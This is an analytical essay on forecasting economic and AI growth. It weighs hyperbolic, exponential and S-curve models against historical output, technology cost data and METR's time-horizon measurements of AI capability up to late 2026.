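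The date of the next mode is even less certain. If the industrial mode ends after as much growth as the foraging or farming mode did, the next mode should already have arrived, in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of measuring how long a mode lasts give dates between 2067 and 2120. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because most people who heard it will die before anyone can check it.

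The argument rests on two economic transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. The third speed-up comes from comparing brain size with output. Two similar ratios could easily be a coincidence, and they can't show that a third transition is coming. Hanson seems to have grown more cautious. The May 2000 version of his paper concludes that the economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, while the later version quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* reads "could see".

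### Roodman's random shocks

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) treats wars and plagues as part of the growth process. Growth in the model depends on the economy's size, so a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Most people who fit a curve to history instead treat such shocks as errors around it, which implies that output simply returned to trend after the Black Death. Roodman's model produces a range of possible paths with their probabilities. In half of the paths that start from the present, output reaches infinity by about 2047.

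Recent history fits this badly. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double each time since the year 0:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The next doubling took more than 20 years by the same source's count. Up to 1975, the growth in the table looks hyperbolic, with some noise. If that trend had continued, the next two doublings would have taken about seven and four years, and the economy would have been growing by around 18 per cent a year before 1990. Roodman's model includes random shocks, but it treats each period's shock as independent of the last, so half a century of slow growth would require repeated negative shocks. A lasting change in the growth process, such as the fall in birth rates, explains the slowdown better.

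Roodman takes the result of infinite output as a sign that an economy which grows faster as it gets bigger is inherently unstable, not as a forecast. The same feedback works in reverse, so a large enough loss of people or output slows recovery and makes the economy more vulnerable to the next shock.

### How much the ancient figures can show

Nobody measured world output before modern times. The economist Brad DeLong, whose figures Hanson used, estimated it from population, with a simple rule linking population growth to income per person. Because the output figures for most of history are derived from population, agreement between the two series is not extra evidence.

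The population figures are also weak. Hanson discarded the standard numbers from before 10,000 BC because they were forty-year-old speculations from a single source. Even the population in the year 1 is uncertain. Kremer's table gives 170 million people then and 265 million in the year 1000, or growth of 0.04 per cent a year. Other widely used estimates for the year 1 are about 300 million, which would mean the population shrank over the next thousand years if Kremer's figure for 1000 is right.

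The growth rates in Kremer's own data don't rise smoothly either. Population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 200 BC, then by only 0.05 per cent a year for the next 1,200 years, although there were more people to have ideas. Kremer could treat the fall of empires as random setbacks within his model, but a historian could equally say that growth came in separate episodes with separate causes.

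Separate growth modes fit the data at least as well as a single curve. Hanson reports an average error of about 1.7 per cent for his modes and 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Some of that advantage is automatic, because the modes have more adjustable parameters. Roodman grants, in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may add little to verbal argument.

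World totals also smooth out sudden changes in individual regions. Britain industrialised first, then much of Europe and North America, then Japan, and later China. If ten equally large regions each jumped from almost no growth to 3 per cent a year, one every 20 years, world growth would climb gradually for nearly two centuries. A smooth world curve is therefore consistent with Hanson's jumps.

The choice between these views matters for AI because they give different reasons to expect faster growth. On Kremer's view, the acceleration had a known cause that stopped working, and growth could accelerate again if something replaced that cause. On Hanson's view, faster growth modes appear occasionally, for reasons that may differ each time, so a third jump is possible but no one knows what would cause it.

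### Could AI restore the loop?

Machines could restore Kremer's loop. Alexander's *1960* (2019) argues that wealth used to produce more researchers through population growth, that this stopped around 1960, and that AI may let people turn money into researchers directly. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly suggests that human fertility might no longer limit growth once machines can do human work.

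Today investment buys buildings and equipment but not workers. If output depends 40 per cent on capital and 60 per cent on labour, doubling all the capital raises output by only about 32 per cent, and each further doubling requires twice as much investment for the same percentage gain. If machines could do every kind of work, investment would buy labour too, and doubling both inputs would double output.

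Suppose such an economy reinvests 20 per cent of its output, and each dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year. Ignoring wear and tear, it grows by 10 per cent a year, which is still exponential growth, though faster than usual. But the machines also do research. If they find ways to make a dollar's worth of machines produce a dollar of output a year, growth rises to 20 per cent, and the larger economy can then fund more research. Growth is super-exponential for as long as new ideas keep coming quickly enough, which depends on how fast research gets harder.

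Economists often call growth in world output explosive when it reaches 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At that pace output doubles in a little over two and a half years. Hanson's model of an economy with machine intelligence, cited on Overcoming Bias, raises growth from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent. This is explosive too, and with continuous compounding it implies a doubling time of about 18 months. Hanson got a much shorter doubling time, two weeks, by extending the historical pattern. The difference is a reason to distrust the two-week figure, because the model describes what the machines would do and the extrapolation does not.

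Davidson examined the case for explosive growth in a 2021 report. Critics had pointed out that the world economy has never grown at anything near 30 per cent a year, and that no large part of it is growing explosively now. He replied that growth has sped up greatly over history, and that 120 years of fairly steady growth aren't enough to rule out another increase. This answers the claim that explosive growth is impossible, but does little to show that it is likely. The harder objection concerns the work that machines can't do.

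Lower birth rates have not reduced GDP, according to a 2026 working paper by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott that Straus describes in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*. One possible reason is that firms short of young workers buy more labour-saving equipment. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative cautions that responses in the age of AI may differ from those of past decades. Keeping output steady with fewer workers is also much easier than making it grow explosively.

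Estimates published in 2025 put AI's effect on economic growth far below 30 per cent a year. Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will profitably affect within ten years, about 5 per cent, by the average saving on those tasks, about 15 per cent. This gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 per cent over the decade. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected AI to raise American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035.

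These figures are low mainly because they rest on the assumption that AI affects a small share of tasks, based on what language models could do at the time. They are of little use for predicting output in an economy where machines do nearly everything. Suppose production needs 100 tasks in equal amounts, with one worker on each. If machines take over five tasks at almost no cost, the 100 workers can spread across the other 95, and output rises by about 5 per cent. If machines take over 90, all the workers can move to the last ten, and output rises tenfold. At 99 tasks, it rises a hundredfold. In each case growth then stops, because the tasks still done by humans limit output.

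Work that only people can do is one such bottleneck. Others are energy, minerals, land, the time it takes to build a factory, experiments that can't be hurried, and laws that require a human to sign off. The usual reply is that high prices give firms a strong reason to get round a bottleneck, but firms can't always do so quickly. The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. A tenfold rise in output over ten years means growth of 26 per cent a year, close to the explosive threshold, while the same rise over fifty years means less than 5 per cent a year, which several countries reach today.

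## Histories of individual technologies

World output combines the effects of thousands of technologies, so its growth rate shows little about how any one of them developed. Records for single technologies usually cover only a few decades, but they are far more precise than estimates of ancient population. They also track how many people use a technology separately from how good or cheap it is, and the two are easily confused.

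### Adoption and performance

Adoption usually follows an S-curve because sellers run out of new buyers. Suppose households buy an appliance after seeing one in a neighbour's home. When 1 million out of 100 million households own one, nearly every neighbour is a possible customer, and sales grow in proportion to the number of owners. By the time 90 million own one, nine neighbours in ten already have it, so sales fall as ownership approaches the limit of 100 million households.

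Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes (2017), in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*, fitted a logistic curve to the world's nuclear capacity and got a ceiling of 364 to 376 gigawatts (GW) and an inflection point in 1982–83. The table uses the midpoints of these ranges, and the actual figure for 2025 comes from the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026).

| Year | Fitted S-curve (GW) | Actual capacity (GW) |
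|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 22 | 16 |
| 1980 | 135 | 133 |
| 1990 | 310 | 318 |
| 2000 | 362 | 350 |
| 2010 | 369 | 374 |
| 2025 | 370 | 407 |

Nuclear electricity in the United States generally became two or three times as expensive over the period studied in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). This helps to explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors even though fuel supply wasn't limiting nuclear power's growth.

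Solar panels came into use at about the same time, but their cost followed a very different path, falling from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. That 2,330-fold fall means the cost halved about every five years on average. Cost must have some floor, since panels need materials and labour, but the number of potential buyers doesn't set that floor. Similarly, the number of people using AI will level off once everyone who wants it has it, whether or not the systems are still improving.

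### How predictable are falling costs?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, to test six rules for predicting costs. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with the actual costs after that date.

The two best-known rules, Moore's law and Wright's law, did about equally well, though Wright's was slightly more accurate. Moore's law, in its general form, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. A rule that combined both laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it.

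The two laws performed almost equally well because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If total production doubles every five years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 per cent, cost falls by 20 per cent every five years, and both laws give the same forecast. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that the two laws' errors are highly correlated.

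Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, so steady improvement is common but not universal. Their rates of improvement vary enormously:

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 44% | 14 months |
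| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar panels | 10% | 7 years |
| Beer (Japan) | 3% | 23 years |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

In their model, cost changes each year by its average rate plus a random shock, and the shocks last. If a shortage makes panels 10 per cent dearer than expected this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10 per cent. The expected squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows in proportion to

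h + h²/m

where h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from shocks piling up, and the second from misjudging the average rate. With five years of data, the formula gives 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead, so the typical error is about three times as large. In more than 6,000 test forecasts, errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts. They were larger than it implies, however, because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next.

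Extending the trend in solar panel prices from 2013 gives about 15 cents a watt in 2030. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 per cent chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

They also found that the fastest-improving technologies are the least predictable. A typical yearly shock moved the cost of transistors by about a quarter, but the cost of milk by only 2 per cent. AI's progress is presumably fast and hard to predict, like that of transistors.

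This is much better evidence for exponential growth than any list of milestones, because the researchers tested forecasts on data they had held back. It is still biased towards successful products, because a product that fails after three years has no 30-year price series.

### What keeps an exponential going

The number of people working on chips has grown, but Moore's law describes progress only as a function of time, which makes it look automatic. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a team of the original size would now need about 36 years for a doubling that the industry achieved in two.

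So progress can stay steadily exponential even as it gets harder, because effort rises too. Chip-makers could afford the extra researchers because cheaper chips found more uses, which brought in more revenue. This links the cost curve to the adoption curve. Under Wright's law, costs fall more slowly once sales stop growing, because each doubling of total production takes longer. Suppose firms have made 100 million units of a product and now make 14 million a year. If sales keep growing in proportion to total production, that total doubles every five years. If sales level off instead, the next three doublings take about 7, 14 and 29 years.

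Nagy and colleagues couldn't test this properly, because annual production rarely fell in their data. The distinction matters for AI because spending, computing power and the number of researchers have all been rising, and a long run of steady improvement under those conditions doesn't show what would happen if they stopped rising. Recursive self-improvement could also matter even if it produced no sudden jump, because AI systems doing research could supply more effort after firms had run out of people to hire.

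### Steps and jumps

Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, studied 14 technologies in four industries and found that performance improved in irregular steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp gains. Some rival technologies overtook each other several times, and others never did. This differs from the pattern often shown in business textbooks, where a new technology starts out worse than the old one, improves along an S-curve, overtakes it once and levels off above it.

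A technology can follow an exponential trend and still progress in steps. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10 per cent a year on average, but it varied so much from year to year that it would be expected to rise in about one year out of four under Farmer and Lafond's model. Five years of data may therefore show a standstill and a sudden drop, even when the trend is visible over forty years.

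The largest search for jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020. Its researchers measured each jump in years of ordinary progress. Suppose a record has been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine raises it by 200 units five years after the last measurement. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years and large if at least 100. They called it "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it.

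The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused all 14. Grace (2020) reported another five events that caused robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years. Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had at least one large, robust jump. This share is closer to an upper limit than to an average, because the researchers picked trends where they expected jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a looser standard and found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies.

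The size of a jump depends heavily on the earlier trend, and also on what is measured. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in building height, mainly because records had hardly risen since the pyramids. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth was hyperbolic. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy per kilogram, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar.

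This definition also makes jumps harder to detect when the trend is fast. If some measure of AI doubled every year, only a sudden thousandfold rise would count as a ten-year jump. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won the main contest in 2012, but the survey had only two earlier years of results for comparison. It also would not have counted a jump of two or three years, which could matter a great deal in a field that moves this fast.

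Some jumps also started a period of faster growth. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 it jumped by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at that rate, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. In the later *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts judges large jumps in existing trends to be rare. It treats a measure that starts from zero as a separate case, because there is no earlier trend to break. A wholly new AI ability would be such a case.

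### Why S-curve forecasts fail before the midpoint

Early data show an S-curve's growth rate but almost nothing about its ceiling. According to *Sigmoids behaving badly*, after the inflection point the data give a good estimate of the ceiling but a poor one of the initial growth rate.

Growth may not slow in the way a logistic curve assumes. Suppose it stays exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Then even perfect measurements below 500 couldn't show whether the ceiling was 1,000 or 2,000. Something like this can happen with a new product if the enthusiasts who buy it first behave differently from everyone else.

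Curve-fitting programs still produce an estimate, which tends to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. A paper from July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and by the following year the true number was at least ten times that. Forecasters have also repeatedly predicted that world oil production was about to peak, but it has kept rising.

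Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the error in the ceiling by fitting about 35,000 S-curves to artificial data. Their rule of thumb, in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), applies when the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent. The fitted ceiling should then be within 20 per cent of the true one, with 90 per cent confidence. (Modis later gave the confidence as 95 per cent.)

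This result is reassuring only to someone who already knows that the growth is logistic and at least half complete. The artificial data came from true S-curves, but real data may not. A forecaster also can't know whether the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling, which the fit is supposed to estimate.

Solar power shows how S-curve forecasts can be too low. At the end of 2015, the world had 229 GW of solar capacity. Hansen and colleagues fitted an S-curve with an inflection point in 2013–14 and a ceiling of 314 to 397 GW. They expected wind and solar together to level off at about 1,600 GW around 2030, or 1,800 GW in their most optimistic case. According to IRENA, solar capacity alone had reached 2,397 GW by the end of 2025, and solar and wind together had reached almost 3,700 GW. The world added 514 GW of solar capacity in 2025, more than the fitted ceiling for total solar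 capacity.

Hansen and colleagues had tested their method by fitting S-curves to nuclear and hydroelectric data from before 1985, and the predicted ceilings were within 20 per cent of the real ones. But by 1985 both technologies were past their inflection points, where S-curve fits work well, while solar only appeared to be past its own.

The exponential forecast was also wrong, because it was too high. The exponential that Hansen and colleagues fitted, extended from the 2015 level, gives between 4,600 and 7,600 GW for 2025, roughly two to three times the actual figure. Growth slowed to an average of about 26 per cent a year but was still far from stopping. Rypdal (2018), in *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred*, gave the best answer available at the time, which was that the data could not show which curve was right.

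Hansen and colleagues had reason to expect a limit, because solar panels all produce power at the same hours, which lowers the price of electricity just when their owners want to sell it. But cheaper panels can stay profitable at lower prices, and the costs of wind and solar power were still falling in 2025, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*. As costs fall, the number of possible buyers grows, which raises the limit.

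### Evolutionary patterns in AI itself

Two papers from 2026 apply ideas from evolutionary biology to AI. One of them, *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026), collects 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. In these experiments, researchers removed or changed one part of a neural network and measured how its performance changed. Spiro treats each change as a mutation. Of the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68 per cent made the network worse, 19 per cent made little difference and 13 per cent improved it. In the organisms he used for comparison, between 1 and 6 per cent of mutations are beneficial. He attributes the higher share of improvements in AI to engineers searching deliberately, and argues that the overall shape of the distribution matches biology.

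That comparison is weak. Engineers put each component in because they thought it would help, so removing one usually does harm, as it would in a car. Spiro acknowledges that software shows a similar pattern when testers damage it on purpose. For most of the organisms, he had no measurements of individual mutations, so he generated artificial data from published summaries. The share of beneficial changes also depends on how the data were collected. None of the 140 experiments he gathered by hand improved the network, but 15 per cent of the 795 that a language model extracted did.

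Spiro also counted 125 named network designs that appeared between 2012 and 2024. A logistic curve fits the running total very closely and levels off at about 142, which would put AI designs 88 per cent of the way to saturation. Only 17 designs would remain to be named, fewer than the 19 he counted in 2021 alone. However, running totals smooth out yearly variation, so a close fit is easy to get. The catalogue may also be missing recent designs that are not yet well known. Like a count of fossil genera, even a correct count of designs would not measure ability, because one design can support years of better models.

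To test for bursts, Spiro divided the standard deviation of the yearly counts by their average and got 0.53. This is lower than the values for Cambrian trilobites (0.79) and for mammals after the extinction of the large dinosaurs (2.19), though he describes it as lying between them. It also isn't evidence of bursts, because a smooth S-curve that starts with three to five designs in 2012, reaches 125 in 2024 and would level off at 142 gives about 0.45 to 0.55. The yearly additions on such a curve vary this much because they rise and then fall.

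The second paper, *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026), is more descriptive. It describes AI history since 1943 as long periods of stasis broken by rapid change, and divides it into five eras. The boundaries are the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the collapse of expert systems in the 1980s, AlexNet in 2012, and the 2017 introduction of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The paper splits the current era into four epochs, using events such as the release of ChatGPT.

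Baciak and colleagues propose measuring the entropy of AI systems' shares of use in each setting, which is high when use is spread evenly and low when one system dominates. They define a burst as a rise in entropy faster than some threshold, but they don't set the threshold, and they leave calibration against real data to future work.

The definition would also miss some obvious upheavals. If ten systems have equal shares, the entropy is 2.30. If a newcomer then takes 90 per cent of all use and leaves the original ten with 1 per cent each, the entropy falls to 0.56, so the takeover doesn't count as a burst. If one dominant system completely replaces another, the entropy is zero both before and after.

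Neither paper measures stasis as Eldredge and Gould meant it, in which a species keeps the same form for most of its existence. Researchers could test for this more directly by following one family of networks, such as transformers, from version to version. They could record which components changed each year and check whether most of the changes happened when a new branch split off.

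## Measurements of AI capability

Tests measure AI ability more directly than counts of network designs do, but most have a top score. Results therefore level off even if the systems keep improving, as a chess program's share of games won does. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, wanted a measure without a maximum. It chose the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

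### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. It then times professional engineers as they attempt the tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that about four people typically try each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR has too few valid times, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

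Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and p is the model's chance of success. More capable models have a higher a, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a given success rate, and reports horizons for 50 and 80 per cent.

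tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists the horizons of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two points are enough to calculate the rest of the curve:

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

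GPT-5 had about one chance in four at a task that takes an engineer a full working day. METR bases the horizon on how long tasks take people, and leaves out the time GPT-5 itself spent. A 50 per cent horizon mostly marks the length at which a model can do about half the tasks, rather than the length at which it succeeds in half its attempts at each task. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model either passed all its attempts at a task or failed them all in 83 per cent of cases, when independent attempts would have given about 60 per cent.

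### From seven months to under four

In its first report, in March 2025, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It predicted that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take people a month. The doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months, and the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, according to METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

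A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of ten. Going from 27 hours to 167 hours, a working month, takes 2.6 doublings, or about 18 months at the old rate and nine or ten months at the new one.

Comparing figures from different dates is risky because METR has changed its tasks. METR (2026) expanded the set in January from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The November update added longer, more open-ended tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. After Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she concluded that AI agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks by December.

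METR's figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast she had given up. If the February figure of 12 hours had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 68 hours by November. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the new tasks are harder than earlier tasks of the same length, although a slowdown would also fit these two numbers. The February figure was also uncertain, since few tasks were long enough to test the model. Of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably.

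### An S-curve fitted to the same data

METR also considered an S-curve in its first report, and put the inflection point far in the future. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to newer data, using 15 models that each led the field at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this fit the fastest growth was already over.

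They also proposed a reason for growth to slow. In their second model, ability has two components. One is the base model, which improved as developers used more data and larger networks. The other is reasoning, the training that gets a model to work through a problem step by step before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each component follows its own S-curve, and the two multiply:

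horizon = c × base × (1 + d × reasoning)

The constants c and d set how much each part contributes. A model without reasoning training scores on its base alone.

Multiplying S-curves can produce long stretches of apparently exponential growth. If two components each double every year, their product quadruples every year. When the first component levels off, the product still doubles every year, and growth stops only when the second levels off too. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of evenly spaced components. In their fit, the base component passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. After that, progress would level off without another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

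They compared the curves by squared error, the average squared gap between the horizon a curve gives and the horizon METR measured.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure tried to match | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | the horizons themselves | 27 |
| Two S-curves multiplied | passes and failures on tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | logarithms of the horizons | 340 |
| Two exponentials multiplied | passes and failures on tasks | 2,875 |

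The comparison between errors of 27 and 340 is heavily biased in favour of the S-curve. The sizes of the errors suggest that the horizons are in minutes. If a curve puts GPT-5's horizon 10 per cent too low, it misses by about 14 minutes, which adds 188 to the sum of squares. If it gives an early model a horizon of 1 minute instead of 0.1, it is wrong by a factor of ten, yet this adds less than 1. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the newest few models, and a curve can score well while badly misjudging the first five years. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 per cent miss counts the same for every model.

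METR's exponential was thus compared with a curve fitted to minimise the score used in the comparison, although METR's own fit had not minimised it. The bottom row of the table shows how much this matters. Two multiplied exponentials can reproduce METR's single one if the reasoning part is set close to zero, so with the same fitting procedure their error shouldn't be much larger than METR's, but it is eight times as large. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, noting that their models have more adjustable parameters and that nobody tested any of the curves on data held back from the fit.

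Later results give a better test. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. Ge and colleagues don't state a ceiling, but doubling the horizons measured around June 2025 gives a rough estimate. According to tdo, OpenAI's o3, from April, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, from July, had one of 1 hour 50 minutes. The ceiling would therefore be between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

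| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 h |

The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gave the figure for Opus 4.5 in early January, so a model had passed the implied ceiling a month before the paper appeared. By November the best models were at seven to nine times that ceiling. METR's changes to its task set could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

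The two-part model allows more growth, but its ceiling is probably still too low. Ge and colleagues report that its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. A horizon of one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months, reaches about five hours by then. The reasoning component would be near its midpoint, so the ceiling would be very roughly ten hours, less than METR's February 2026 estimate for Opus 4.6.

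But Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the exponential forecast was fragile, not to make a forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They were right that it was fragile, since the data they had couldn't rule out either curve. The dates they got were close to the present, which is typical of S-curves fitted to unfinished growth. Those dates proved wrong, which makes an early plateau untenable, but growth so far would look the same with a plateau at 100 hours or at 10,000. Their question about the next breakthrough is also still open, and it can't be answered from past growth, any more than the fifth technology in a series of S-curves can be predicted from the first four.

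### Whether human time measures difficulty

All these curves assume that tasks get harder for AI in a regular way as they take people longer. In METR's formula, difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it.

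Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same size on METR's chart. When both sets of curves were fitted to some families of tasks and used to predict results on the others, the alternative curves beat METR's on all twelve scores.

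This could make steady progress look like a burst. If models improve at a constant rate, their horizons will seem to jump as they pass through the flat stretch. But the stretch affects models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes. It can't explain the fast growth of 2026, which occurred at horizons well above 30 minutes, where METR's straight line fits closely. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated ability without converting it into time, their rescaled estimates almost exactly matched METR's original points.

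The existing tasks stop at about 30 hours, so the relationship between task length and difficulty for AI is unknown beyond that point. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should continue in a straight line. If week-long tasks turn out to be unusually hard for AI, the trend will seem to stall even if models keep improving at the same rate.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) adjusted for people's failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks nobody finished. None of these adjustments changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. The horizons were much less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the difference between engineers could multiply or divide them by 2.3.

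Both findings can be true because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the line up without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the trend by a little over four months. The slope would be wrong if METR had timed more skilled engineers on the harder tasks, since those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

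### Did progress speed up?

A drop in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 suggests acceleration, but noise or a lucky run of releases might look similar. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: METR's time horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale; a measure of mathematics; and WeirdML V2, which covers unusual machine-learning problems.

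Epoch AI's researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. They fitted each curve to the data up to some point, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Testing on later data gives curves with more parameters no automatic advantage. Because the researchers used the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line in their test means exponential growth in the time horizon.

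On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for models without reasoning training and one for models with it. The second line began with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the first. On this account, AI progress moved abruptly from one exponential to a faster one, rather like Hanson's growth modes but within a few years. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test doesn't establish which curve progress is following.

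Both Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues attribute the surge to the same cause, but Epoch AI fits a steeper line to it, while Ge and colleagues fit the steep part of an S-curve. The next two years of data can distinguish between the two fits, but the data up to early 2026 could not.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

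### Where feedback is slow or unclear

Checkable answers matter because much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can mark thousands of attempts a minute, but badly when the result takes a year or experts disagree about what counts as good, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

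METR's November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so progress on those tasks lags but has not stopped.

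Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models office tasks that its own staff do. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

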